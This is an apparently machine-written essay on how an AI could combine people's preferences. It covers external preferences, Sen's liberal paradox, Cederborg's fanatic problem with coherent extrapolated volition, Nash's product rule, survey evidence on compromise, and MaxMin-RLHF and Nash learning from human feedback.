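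The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which a prejudiced majority finds it disagreeable even to know that a small minority is there. A utilitarian calculation could favour removing the minority. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, since no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews strongly enough to outweigh the suffering they caused. Chang answers that however mild the hatred, enough haters will outweigh a small enough group of victims. Preferences about other people can also do harm without justifying an atrocity, for instance by tipping a close decision about immigration or segregation.

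A system that uses only utilities can't exclude any of them because of where they come from. Sen compared two ways for a poor person to gain at a rich person's expense. In one, the government redistributes some money. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it. If each person's utility is the same in both cases, a system that adds up utilities ranks the cases as equally good.

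### Counting Sarah twice

Affection can distort the sum too. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin imagines a community that includes a woman called Sarah. A constitution that counted her preferences twice would be plainly unfair. But if the constitution counted everyone's preferences equally, and many people loved Sarah and wanted her preferences to count double, satisfying those people would give her much of what the unfair constitution would have given her. For example, if 1,000 admirers each gain 0.001 points for every point Sarah gains, each of her points adds 2 points to the total.

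Dworkin had earlier called this double counting, because the total includes Sarah's preferences once for her and again through her admirers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preferences count twice. The admirers have their own preferences about Sarah, and an AI that ignored those preferences would undercount the admirers. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, and Dworkin later wrote that he meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

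Dworkin's argument is about consistency. He thinks utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, with nobody more entitled than anyone else to have their preferences satisfied. A utilitarian can therefore stay neutral between someone who likes poetry and someone who likes push-pin, a children's game. But suppose a Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarianism implies that this is unjust, so Dworkin thinks a utilitarian can't consistently hold that officials should both defeat the Nazi's aim and work to fulfil it.

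Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction. A utilitarian can believe that a political view is false, argue against it, and still think that satisfying the people who hold it has some value. Dworkin's argument would also exclude preferences based on any other rival theory, even one as different from Nazism as Rawls's. The argument also applies poorly to Sarah's admirers if they simply like her and have no theory about what she deserves. Chang would exclude their preferences for a different reason. If adding up preferences is meant to show equal concern for everyone, letting people's unequal concern for one another decide the result defeats that purpose.

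This is the better argument, and the multipliers support it, because the designers chose equal weights but the system ended up with weights based on popularity. It won't persuade someone who favours adding up satisfaction because doing so gives people as much as possible of whatever they want. Someone with that view has no reason to exclude what people want for Sarah.

### Which preferences to drop

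Removing some preferences before adding up the rest is called *laundering* preferences, a phrase Chang takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Harsanyi wanted to remove antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our obligations to other people come from general goodwill towards them, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of spite. In his view, a sadist still belongs to the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality. Harsanyi at first counted people's special concern for their family and friends, but by 1988 he had come to agree with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones.

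Stuart Armstrong's *Combining individual preference utility functions* sets out the same two options for an AI that has learned everyone's preferences. The AI could drop all preferences about other people, or only the "anti-altruistic" ones, such as wanting others to suffer.

| What Ana wants | Drop all preferences about others | Drop only hostile ones |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister to recover from an illness | Dropped | Kept |
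| Strangers to have basic human rights | Dropped | Kept |
| Her neighbours to keep up the local festivals | Dropped | Kept |
| To have more status than Ben | Dropped | Unclear |
| The man who robbed her to suffer for it | Dropped | Kept, as retribution for a victim |
| Criminals she has never met to suffer for justice's sake | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ben to listen to music, because she thinks it is good for him | Dropped | Kept |

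Dropping everything in the middle column is simple and protects Ben completely from what others think of him. But Armstrong points out that it would also remove most preferences over social and cultural systems, because a culture consists largely of how other people behave. This matters for Russell's reply to Gardels. A communitarian wants to live in a certain way herself, but she also wants to live among people who keep their obligations to one another, and that second preference is external. An AI that ignored it would treat everyone as an individualist, which is what Gardels was worried about.

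Some of her preference may be personal, since the festivals are part of her own life. Dworkin saw the same problem in objections to public displays of pornography. People who object may disapprove of those who buy it, or they may want certain surroundings for themselves and their children, and he doubts that our vocabulary for motives can separate the two, even in our own case. He would allow restrictions based on mixed motives only if they do no serious damage to the people they restrict. This could permit rules about shop signs but not a ban on private reading. An AI that learns from behaviour would find it even harder to separate motives, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want.

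Dropping only hostile preferences keeps the ones behind culture and kindness, but somebody has to decide what counts as hostile. Armstrong asks what clearly separates wanting higher status from wanting others to have lower status. If Ana cares about the gap between her position and Ben's, raising her by one step and lowering him by one step satisfy her equally. Dropping such preferences makes no difference if everyone cares equally about how far they stand above or below the average, because those distances always add up to zero, and so do the gains and losses in satisfaction. But if Ana cares about status three times as much as others do, an AI that counts these preferences will raise her status by lowering other people's.

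Envy and resentment are also less clearly antisocial than sadism. A nurse who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same work may just be noticing that the pay gap is unfair, and an AI that disregarded all resentment would disregard her complaint too.

The last row of the table shows a larger gap. Ana's wish for Ben to listen to music isn't hostile, but Ben could still lose his silence if enough people share it. Armstrong thinks people might negotiate a compromise that drops hostile preferences, because they tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling others. That may be true of most people, but dropping hostile preferences doesn't protect Ben from well-meaning people who do want to control him.

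An AI could also exclude too many preferences if it judged them by why people hold them. In 1977 Dworkin suggested excluding personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who did this would see the ascetic's choices as distorted and try to get him to consume more. Likewise, Russell's household robot would have to ignore the wishes of a vegetarian who avoids meat on moral grounds. Chang proposes judging a preference by what it is about rather than where it came from. The robot would then count the vegetarian's preference about her own dinner, whatever her reasons, but not her preference about her neighbours' dinner.

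### Whether kindness costs the kind

Counting people's concern for others can also work against the people who have it. Suppose an AI has 10 hours of help to divide between Ana and Ben, and each person's personal satisfaction is the square root of the hours they get. If neither cares about the other, the highest total comes from giving them 5 hours each. Now suppose Ana also gains half a point for every point Ben gains, while he remains indifferent to her. The AI maximises

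$$\sqrt{a} + 1.5\sqrt{b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are Ana's and Ben's hours, so it gives Ana 3.1 hours and Ben 6.9. If Ana had divided the hours herself, she would have kept 8 and given him 2. Even after adding her pleasure at Ben's gain, she scores 3.07, compared with 3.35 from an even split. She would have done better if she hadn't cared about him.

Dworkin denies that people who favour Sarah lose out in this way. He argues that preferences aren't like votes, because reporting an extra preference to "the utilitarian computer" doesn't reduce the weight of a person's other preferences. An admirer of Sarah therefore has no less for himself than someone who is indifferent to her. This is correct in a plain sum. If Chloe joins Ana and Ben and cares about neither of them, Ana and Chloe get equal hours. Both lose hours to Ben because his multiplier has gone up, even though Chloe never agreed to this.

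But Dworkin's claim fails if the AI first rescales everyone's utilities to give each person an equal say. Suppose Ana's personal preferences cover a range of 10 points and her concern for Ben adds another 5. Zero-to-one scaling divides her scores by 15 and Chloe's by 10, so Ana's personal satisfaction counts two thirds as much as Chloe's. Preferences then do work like votes, because Ana's concern for Ben uses up a third of her say.

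The loss is also larger if the AI tries to make everyone equally well off. Suppose each hour is worth one point and the AI divides 10 hours so that all three people have the same utility. Ben and Chloe get 4 hours each, and Ana gets 2 because Ben's good fortune pleases her, so half of his 4 points count as hers.

Some economists would solve this by leaving altruism out. Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore any concern for others that goes beyond its effect on a person's own welfare, and calls including it a form of multiple counting. Ana's pleasure when Ben does well would still count, but her wish for him to do well would not. This is reasonable when the people she cares about are counted themselves, as Ben is. It is much less reasonable when Ana wants to carry out her dead mother's wishes or protect animals that the AI doesn't count, because nobody else's score will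 stand in for her preference.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

External preferences can also make individual freedom conflict with unanimous agreement. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) argued that if you prefer pink walls to white ones, liberty means you should be able to have them, even if most people would rather your walls were white. He proved that even a minimal version of this liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, it is better.

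His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a lewd. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd read it. The lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather the prude had to.

| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

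Suppose each person has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book.

- If the choice is between the prude reading and nobody reading, it is up to the prude, so nobody reading is better.
- If the choice is between the lewd reading and nobody reading, it is up to the lewd, so the lewd reading is better.
- Both people prefer the prude reading to the lewd reading, so by the Pareto principle the prude reading is better.

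Suppose the prude and the lewd person each have the right to decide whether to read the book. Nobody reading it is then better than the prude reading it, because the prude would rather not. The prude reading it is better than the lewd person reading it, because both of them prefer that. But the lewd person reading it is better than nobody reading it, because the lewd person wants to. Whichever outcome an AI chooses, another one is better according to a right or a unanimous preference.

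The prude's second choice is to read the book himself, which he prefers only to letting the lewd read it. A passage quoted in the blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) wrongly describes the prude's reading as the pair's joint first preference. That would remove the paradox, because the prude would then choose to read the book and nobody's rights would prevent it.

Sen's theorem is more general. No rule can accept every possible set of rankings, always find a best option, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. The book proves this when the two pairs share an option. If they have no option in common, let the first person decide between $x$ and $y$, and the second between $z$ and $w$. Suppose the first person ranks the options $w, x, y, z$ and the second ranks them $y, z, w, x$. Their rights put $x$ above $y$ and $z$ above $w$, while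 both people prefer $w$ to $x$ and $y$ to $z$. This gives another cycle:

$$x \succ y \succ z \succ w \succ x.$$

If both people had the final say over the same pair, they could simply disagree about it.

An AI that maximises a sum avoids such a cycle because each outcome has a single total, but it does so by overriding the rights. Suppose each person scores his best outcome 10, his middle one 6 and his worst 0. The total is then 10 if nobody reads the book, 16 if the prude reads it and 6 if the lewd reads it, so the AI gives the book to the prude, who doesn't want to read it. With other scores it might decide that nobody should read. But it would never choose the lewd under any scores that fit these rankings, because both people score the prude's reading higher. If each person decided for himself, the lewd would read the book.

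Russell's reply to Gardels covered decisions that affect only the people making them, but the lewd person's private reading isn't such a decision, because the prude minds it.

Dropping all external preferences gives the liberal result. The prude personally prefers not to read the book and the lewd personally prefers to read it, so the lewd gets it. But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd, so the AI has overruled a unanimous preference. Dropping only hostile preferences may not change anything, because the prude wants to protect the lewd from moral danger and the lewd might sincerely believe that the book would do the prude good.

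Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is not acceptable as a universal rule. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell concluded from similar conflicts that we should instead base decisions only on people's utilities, because any other notion of fairness will sometimes make everybody worse off. Chang thinks both give up too much. On his view, rights are *alienable*, meaning their owners can waive or trade them. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd agreed to leave it alone, and both would prefer this to letting the lewd read. When preferences conflicted, rights would still protect anyone who wanted to insist on them.

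The trade may be hard to enforce. Once the lewd has promised not to read the book, the prude would rather stop reading it, so somebody has to make sure that he continues. An AI could do this easily by watching them both, but being watched in this way makes their freedom less attractive. Still, a trade the prude has agreed to respects him more than assigning him the book without asking because that maximises total satisfaction.

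### A parliament with one fanatic

Instead of adding up preferences, an AI could let people's representatives negotiate. This idea became part of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would have an AI follow people's improved wishes. The Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that such an AI should act where those wishes agree and mostly leave things alone where they don't. For handling disagreement, it refers to the parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

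Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes how this parliament would work. Everyone has a delegate who perfectly represents their improved wishes. The delegates bargain and then vote once on what the AI should do. They have to bargain as if the AI would draw one vote at random and carry it out, although it will carry out the option with the most votes. This assumption gives even a small minority something to offer, because other people want its votes. Without it, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

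The assumption also gives power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose one of five people is a fanatic who sincerely believes the other four are heretics and deserve to suffer.

| Outcome | Each of the other four | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| A lesser harm to the four | −15 | 25 |
| A great harm to the four | −100 | 100 |
| No deal, with one vote drawn at random | −19.2 | 20 |

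Without a deal, the four vote for ordinary life and the fanatic votes for the great harm. A random draw would give ordinary life a chance of 0.8 and the great harm a chance of 0.2. Each of the four expects

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-100) = -19.2,$$

and the fanatic expects 0.2 × 100 = 20. The lesser harm is better than this for everybody, since −15 is more than −19.2 and 25 is more than 20. All five delegates therefore vote for it, and the AI carries it out. Four people suffer a harm they would have avoided by simply counting the votes.

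With harder bargaining, the delegates could agree on a lottery with an 80% chance of the lesser harm and a 20% chance of ordinary life. The fanatic would still expect 20, and the other four would expect −11.8. But the fanatic won't accept less than 20, so any deal has to hurt the four.

The fanatics can also be much rarer. If they make up a share $f$ of the population and the great harm scores $-G$ for everyone else, the others will accept any certain loss smaller than

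$$fG - (1 - f).$$

In the example this is 20 − 0.8 = 19.2. If only one person in a billion is a fanatic but $G$ is a trillion, it is about 999. The problem grows if the AI is cleverer, because it can think of worse outcomes for the fanatics to vote for. The lesser harm can then be extremely bad and still look trivial on a scale that runs down to the worst thing the AI can imagine.

Giving the delegates a policy of refusing blackmail wouldn't help, because the fanatic isn't bluffing and wants the great harm he votes for. Capping how bad an outcome can score doesn't remove the problem either, since no score in the example goes below −100. A later review posted under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested that the problem could be shown with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, such as cake and spanking. Cederborg's own, far more extreme version involves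 tormenting $10^{15}$ specially created minds for every heretic.

Arbital had presented the parliament as protection for people with strong concerns. A few committed vegans, for instance, could secure protection for animals because hardly anyone else would strongly want to hurt them. The fanatics gain influence in the same way. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the page agreeing with Cederborg that this was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a random draw. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else that would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. Without a deal, the other 99% expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would hand over the entire future to avoid the risk. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

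### Preferences about Steve

Yudkowsky's concession is about the starting point for negotiations. Cederborg thinks the problem is more fundamental and affects any AI that does what a group wants, whether it uses CEV, a majority vote or something else. Billions of other people will determine which preferences such an AI adopts about any one person, say Steve, and he will have no meaningful influence over the choice. Since the worst outcomes are so bad, Cederborg concludes that launching any such AI would be bad for Steve in expectation.

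The five-person example supports only part of this. Ordinary life would win under a plain sum, with a total of 4 against −35 for the lesser harm, and it would also win a majority vote. The random draw let a single fanatic win. But if two of the five were fanatics, the lesser harm would win under a plain sum, with a total of 3 × (−15) + 2 × 25 = 5 against 3 for ordinary life. Cederborg is therefore right that a group's wishes can't guarantee Steve's safety. Whether launching the AI is a bad bet for Steve depends on how many people want to hurt him and how strongly they feel, which Cederborg doesn't estimate.

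He proposes that, in the negotiation, the AI ignore any preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone else. In the example, the AI would ignore the fanatic's wish to harm the other four. The fanatic's delegate would then have no reason to vote for the great harm, and the others would have no reason to offer him anything.

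How much this protects people depends on what "about Steve" means. It has to cover more than preferences that mention him by name, because the fanatic wants all heretics to suffer, whoever they are. For the same reason, Cederborg rejected a reader's suggestion that people could ask the AI to erase all knowledge of them from other people's minds. The fanatic would still want the heretics punished after forgetting who they were.

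The rule also can't cover every preference that would affect Steve if the AI fulfilled it. Suppose Ben and Ana share a room. Ana's wish for music affects Ben, isn't concern for his well-being, and isn't something he would approve of. Ben's wish for silence affects Ana in the same way. Under such a broad rule, the AI would have to ignore both wishes and would have nothing left to base a decision on.

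A more workable test is to hold Ana's life fixed, including everything she hears, and change only Ben's. If her utility changes, that part of her preference is about Ben. She can then ask for music in a shared room but has no say over Ben's room. But she may be upset just to know that he is sitting in silence. If that distress counts as part of her own life, the fanatic can appeal to his own distress too. Dworkin discusses a British committee on obscenity that refused to count this kind of distress, because people would have no real liberty if others could restrict what they do just because the thought of it upset them. Cederborg's rule seems to need the same exclusion, though a system that maximises pleasure would have to treat the distress like any other pain.

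"Concern" is harder to pin down. A fanatic might want Steve to suffer because he believes that suffering will save Steve's soul. If concern only requires a sincere wish to benefit Steve, the rule allows this preference. If concern has to fit Steve's own idea of what is good for him, it adds little to the condition that he would approve. If it has to fit the true theory of well-being, the designers must decide which theory that is. Cederborg argues that essentially any common-sense reading would exclude the fanatics in his example, who want heretics hurt as much as possible. That seems right, but it would be harder to exclude people who hurt others in the belief that it is good for them. Better information might change some of these people's minds, as proponents of CEV hope, but only if they are mistaken about facts.

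The approval condition also has a drawback. If Steve is a murderer, he won't approve of anyone's wish to see him punished, so the AI would have to ignore that wish even in his victims' families. Armstrong's second option would probably keep the families' wish for retribution. Under the approval condition, the AI could still lock Steve up because other people want to be safe, since that preference is about their own lives.

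The rule also doesn't prevent favouritism. The wishes of Sarah's admirers count as concern for her well-being, so she keeps her multiplier of 2, and Steve may still get less because people like her more.

The rule also protects only the people whose preferences the AI consults. Suppose the fanatic wants the AI to create new minds and make them suffer, without involving Steve or the others. The rule would not exclude that preference. If the other four find the idea horrifying, their delegates will again have to offer the fanatic something in exchange for giving it up.

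## Choosing by product, minimum or vote

An AI that ignores some of what people want for one another still has to combine what they want for themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben want to spend an evening together and could go to a concert, see a film or take a walk. If they can't agree, each stays at home, which both score at 0.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
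| Film | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| Walk | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The concert has the highest sum, the film has the highest product, and the walk has the highest minimum. Dividing all of Ana's scores by 10 does not change her preferences, because a utility function has no fixed unit.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| Film | 0.7 | 3 | 3.7 | **2.1** | 0.7 |
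| Walk | 0.4 | 4 | **4.4** | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The walk now has the highest sum and the concert has the highest minimum. The film still has the highest product, because dividing Ana's scores by 10 divides all three products by 10, which keeps their order the same. An AI that maximises the product therefore needs to know each person's zero, which here is the evening at home, but it doesn't need a common unit for Ana and Ben.

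### Nash's bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the product in 1950, for two people who could both gain from an agreement but want different ones. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be what they get if they fail to agree. The *Nash bargaining solution* considers only options that leave neither person below this fallback, including lotteries between options, and picks the one with the largest

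$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

Nash proved that no other rule meets these four conditions:

- Neither person could do better without the other doing worse.
- Rescaling or shifting either person's utilities doesn't change the choice.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they do equally well.
- Removing options that the rule didn't choose doesn't change the choice.

To see how the conditions lead to the film, we can divide Ana's original scores by 7 and Ben's by 3, so that the film scores 1 for each of them. The concert then scores 1.43 for Ana and 0.33 for Ben, and the walk scores 0.57 and 1.33. No option or lottery adds up to more than 2. If Ana and Ben could have any pair of non-negative scores adding up to 2 or less, their positions would be interchangeable, so by the first and third conditions each would get 1, which is what the film gives them. The fourth condition keeps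 the film as the choice when these imaginary options are removed. The second condition makes it the choice under the original scores too.

Economists have disputed the fourth condition. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it, and their solution gives both people the same fraction of the most they could get. Ana could get at most 10 and Ben at most 4, so the solution is a lottery with a 15 in 16 chance of the film and a 1 in 16 chance of the concert. This gives each person about 72% of their maximum.

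The fallback matters more than this dispute does. Here are the products for the same three evenings with different fallbacks.

| If they can't agree | Concert | Film | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at home (0, 0) | 10 | **21** | 16 |
| Ana goes out with a friend (6, 0) | **4** | 3 | Worse for Ana than the fallback |
| Ben has other plans (0, 2) | Worse for Ben than the fallback | 7 | **8** |
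| Ana drums under Ben's window (0, −5) | **60** | 56 | 36 |

Anyone with a good alternative gets more of what they want. That seems fair between friends, but in the last row Ana gets her concert by threatening Ben. The fanatic in the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition gained power in a similar way, because the random draw made failing to agree dangerous for everyone else.

An AI's designers could rule out threats by using what people have now as the fallback. Nobody could then end up worse off than they are today, which would protect Ben, but the same rule would have let slave owners block abolition.

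The result of choosing by product also depends on which options are considered. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob splitting some tokens that are worth more to Bob. Say there are ten tokens, each worth \$1 to Alice and \$10 to Bob. Giving them five each produces the largest product, with \$5 of value for Alice and \$50 for Bob. But if Bob took all ten and paid Alice \$50, he would be no worse off and she would have \$50 instead of \$5. An AI that considered only ways to split the tokens would miss this option.

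### Garrabrant's defence of the product

The Nash solution gives up Harsanyi's independence premise, which says that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options can't change which is better. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will offer Ana and Ben concert tickets, and they need a plan in case no one does. If the plan is the film, their average scores are 8.5 and 2, and the product is 17. If the plan is the walk, the averages are 7 and 2.5, and the product is 17.5. So the AI plans the walk, although it would choose the film if there were no chance of tickets.

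Ana already has an even chance of her favourite evening, so it is sensible to give Ben more say over the rest. But to keep to this plan if the tickets don't come, the AI has to remember what might have happened, as does the system Epstein and Segal described for dividing health and money.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, defends a more general version of the product, in a forum post that Garrabrant calls "mostly propaganda for the Nash Bargaining solution". Imagine choosing for a group without knowing which member you will turn out to be. A utilitarian maximises the average over the people they might be, while an egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, maximises the outcome for whoever does worst. The *geometric average* is a third possibility. If $w_i$ is the probability of being person $i$, it is

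$$u_1^{w_1} \times u_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times u_n^{w_n},$$

where each $u_i$ is that person's average utility, measured from their zero. With equal probabilities, this gives the same choice as the plain product.

| What the AI must settle first | Sum | Minimum | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of being each person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each person's zero | No | Yes | Yes |
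| Each person's unit | Yes | Yes | No |

Garrabrant sees some hope of settling the probabilities and the zeros, but writes "I got nothing" about the units. Of the three, only the geometric average doesn't need the units.

The post also argues that the product reconciles the other two rules. There is always a way to choose the units so that the sum and the minimum both agree with it, provided that everyone can do better than zero at once and lotteries are possible. The scores in Nash's proof are an example. When the film scores 1 for both Ana and Ben, it has the highest total, 2, and also the highest minimum, 1. (Garrabrant first suggested that this almost singled out the product. After a question from Caspar Oesterheld, Garrabrant added that it does so only if everyone must also end up with the same score.)

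This is elegant, but the units come from the answer, so they don't show that Ben's wish for the film is as strong as Ana's. If some desires are stronger than others, the product can't take that into account. Suppose there is one dose of painkiller, Ana has a slight headache, Ben has an agonising migraine, and the fallback is that nobody gets the dose. If Ben gets it with probability $p$, the product is proportional to $p(1-p)$ however much worse his pain is, and it is largest when $p$ is one half. The AI would therefore toss a fair coin, whereas most people would just give Ben the dose.

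Maximising the product also stops utility monsters, because the result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. Garrabrant's example is Cookie Monster, who gets "a bazillion" units of utility from every cookie. If he and nine people share 100 cookies, and each one's utility is proportional to the number they get, an AI that maximises the product of their utilities gives everyone ten.

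Copies are still a problem. If ten identical Bens each count as one person, the AI raises Ben's score to the tenth power, and the walk beats the film by about ten to one. The product is also no help in choosing if even one person can't do better than their fallback, because every option that person would accept then has a product of 0. With eight billion people, some of whom want others to suffer, that could easily happen.

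### What people call the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgements fit the sum or the product better. They asked US adults, recruited through the online marketplace MTurk, to imagine advising a local health department. Each question described three proposals and their effects on three groups of equal size, such as how much each group would save on a medical visit.

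| Proposal | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | \$51 | \$1 | \$1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | \$1 | \$101 | \$101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | \$51 | \$51 | \$51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Other versions used waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants also saw charts showing each proposal's sum as an area, its product as a volume, or both. Each condition had 102 participants, and between them they gave 216 answers to questions on which the two rules disagreed.

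| Charts | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| Areas | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volumes | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |

Random guessing would have given each option a third of the choices. People preferred the option with the highest product even when the chart made the sum easier to see, and even when a different option had the highest minimum. Moore, Levine and Choi (2024), in *Perceptions of Compromise*, had reported the same preference in a conference abstract, and the study later appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

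The result is clear, but it supports multiplying less strongly than it seems to. The question used the phrase "best compromise", which already suggests an option that gives everyone something. All three groups' gains were in the same unit, so the study didn't test the product's main advantage. A sum with a moderate penalty for inequality also gave the same answers as the product on the main set of questions, so people may simply dislike lopsided outcomes. Moore and colleagues don't think participants were multiplying in their heads.

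The sum, the product and the minimum are in fact points on one scale of aversion to inequality. For a number $\alpha$, an AI could maximise

$$\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the sum. Near 1 it gives the same ranking as the product, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches the minimum. On Ana and Ben's original scores, the concert wins until $\alpha$ is about 0.3, the film wins between about 0.3 and 2.6, and the walk wins above that. Many values of $\alpha$ therefore choose the film, as the product does, but only at $\alpha = 1$ can the AI ignore the units of each person's scores.

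Language models favoured the product even more strongly than people did. GPT-4 chose the option with the highest product in 60 to 67 of 72 answers, depending on the condition, and never chose the one with the highest sum. Claude 3 answered similarly. But on the main set of questions where both rules favoured the same option, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 to 26 of 40 cases, so it can't have been applying either rule consistently. Both models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

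The choice of rule matters more often for some problems than for others. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing collections of moral judgements. The rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 everyday dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 comparisons about whom a self-driving car should save. That is around 1% of cases, which could still be many decisions for a system that millions of people use.

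### Training for the worst-off group

Rawls's name is the one most people connect with the minimum, though he applied it to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income, not to satisfied preferences. In AI training, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied it to groups of annotators. Their method sorts people into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and repeats the two steps until the groups settle. It then looks for the model $\pi$ that achieves

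$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(y)\big],$$

where $r_g$ is group $g$'s reward model and $y$ is an answer. In words, it makes the lowest group's average reward as high as possible.

They also proved that a single reward model must fail some groups. A group's minimum loss is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are and $\eta$ is its share of the population. If two groups are equally distinctive, one with 10% of the people therefore has a minimum loss nine times that of one with 90%. In a test on film reviews, most of the simulated annotators wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive text and ignored length. The new method served the minority better, but the models tested are very small and old by current standards.

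The obvious danger is a group that is hard to please. Garrabrant's example is Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and would get very little satisfaction from even the best possible world.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Oscar's group | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer Y | 10 | 10 | 1.1 | **1.1** |

The AI chooses Y, which gives Oscar's group a tenth of a point more than X but gives the first two groups 160 points less. It would choose X if it maximised either the sum or the product.

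Oscar's group may not be badly off. Bradley–Terry fitting learns only the differences between a group's scores, so developers could add 100 to all of that group's rewards without changing any predicted choice. Group 1 or 2 would then have the minimum, and the AI would choose X. Unless developers have an independent way to set each group's zero point, the method may be helping whichever group happens to have low numbers.

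*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that MaxMin-RLHF can estimate groups' rewards inaccurately, and proposes learning the traits that groups share along with their differences. An error about the lowest group affects the whole model. The proposed method doesn't help with Oscar, since his group's low scores could be accurate.

*MPO* (2025) shows that maximising the lowest reward is the same as maximising a weighted average of the groups' rewards when the weights are as unfavourable as possible. With Ana and Ben's original scores, a weighted sum favours the concert if Ben's points count less than 1.5 times as much as Ana's, the film if they count between 1.5 and 3 times as much, and the walk if they count more than 3 times as much. So in this example an AI that uses the product or the minimum acts like one that adds the scores but gives Ben extra weight, though it arrives at that weight differently.

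Choosing by the minimum also protects groups rather than individuals. Someone whose tastes are unusual for their group, like the coffee expert who disliked what other experts liked, can do worse than anyone in Oscar's group.

### Majorities and lotteries

Voting doesn't need units or zeros, because it uses only which of two options each person prefers. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Sometimes there isn't one, as in the earlier example of ten people choosing an evening, where silence beat music by 7 votes to 3, talk beat silence by 7 to 3, and music beat talk by 6 to 4.

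A *maximal lottery* chooses at random in such cases, with probabilities that no other option or lottery can beat on average. Here they are 40% for music, 40% for talk and 20% for silence. Music, for example, loses to silence by 4 votes and beats talk by 2, so its average margin against the lottery is

$$0.2 \times (-4) + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.$$

Silence and talk also come out at 0. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, so listing talk twice would only split its 40%. Near-duplicates can still affect it.

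Nash learning from human feedback, the alternative to RLHF that had the best worst-case guarantee, uses this idea. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes it as a game between two players who each choose a mix of answers and try to win the comparison. When neither can improve their chances by changing their mix alone, each is playing a maximal lottery. The method takes its name from this state, called a Nash equilibrium, and is unrelated to Nash's product.

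*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that the method is pessimistic because it prepares for the opponent that would do best against it, while a chatbot's users aren't opponents. The method's original proponents argued that it could produce more varied answers than RLHF. But as Halpern and colleagues explain, the maximal lottery always chooses a strict Condorcet winner if there is one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the answers vary only when there is no such winner.

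Tests on real language models have so far shown little about disagreement between people. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a practical version of the approach and ran it on two small open models. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, another AI rated them alongside an answer from a stronger model, and training made highly rated answers more likely than poorly rated ones. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%.

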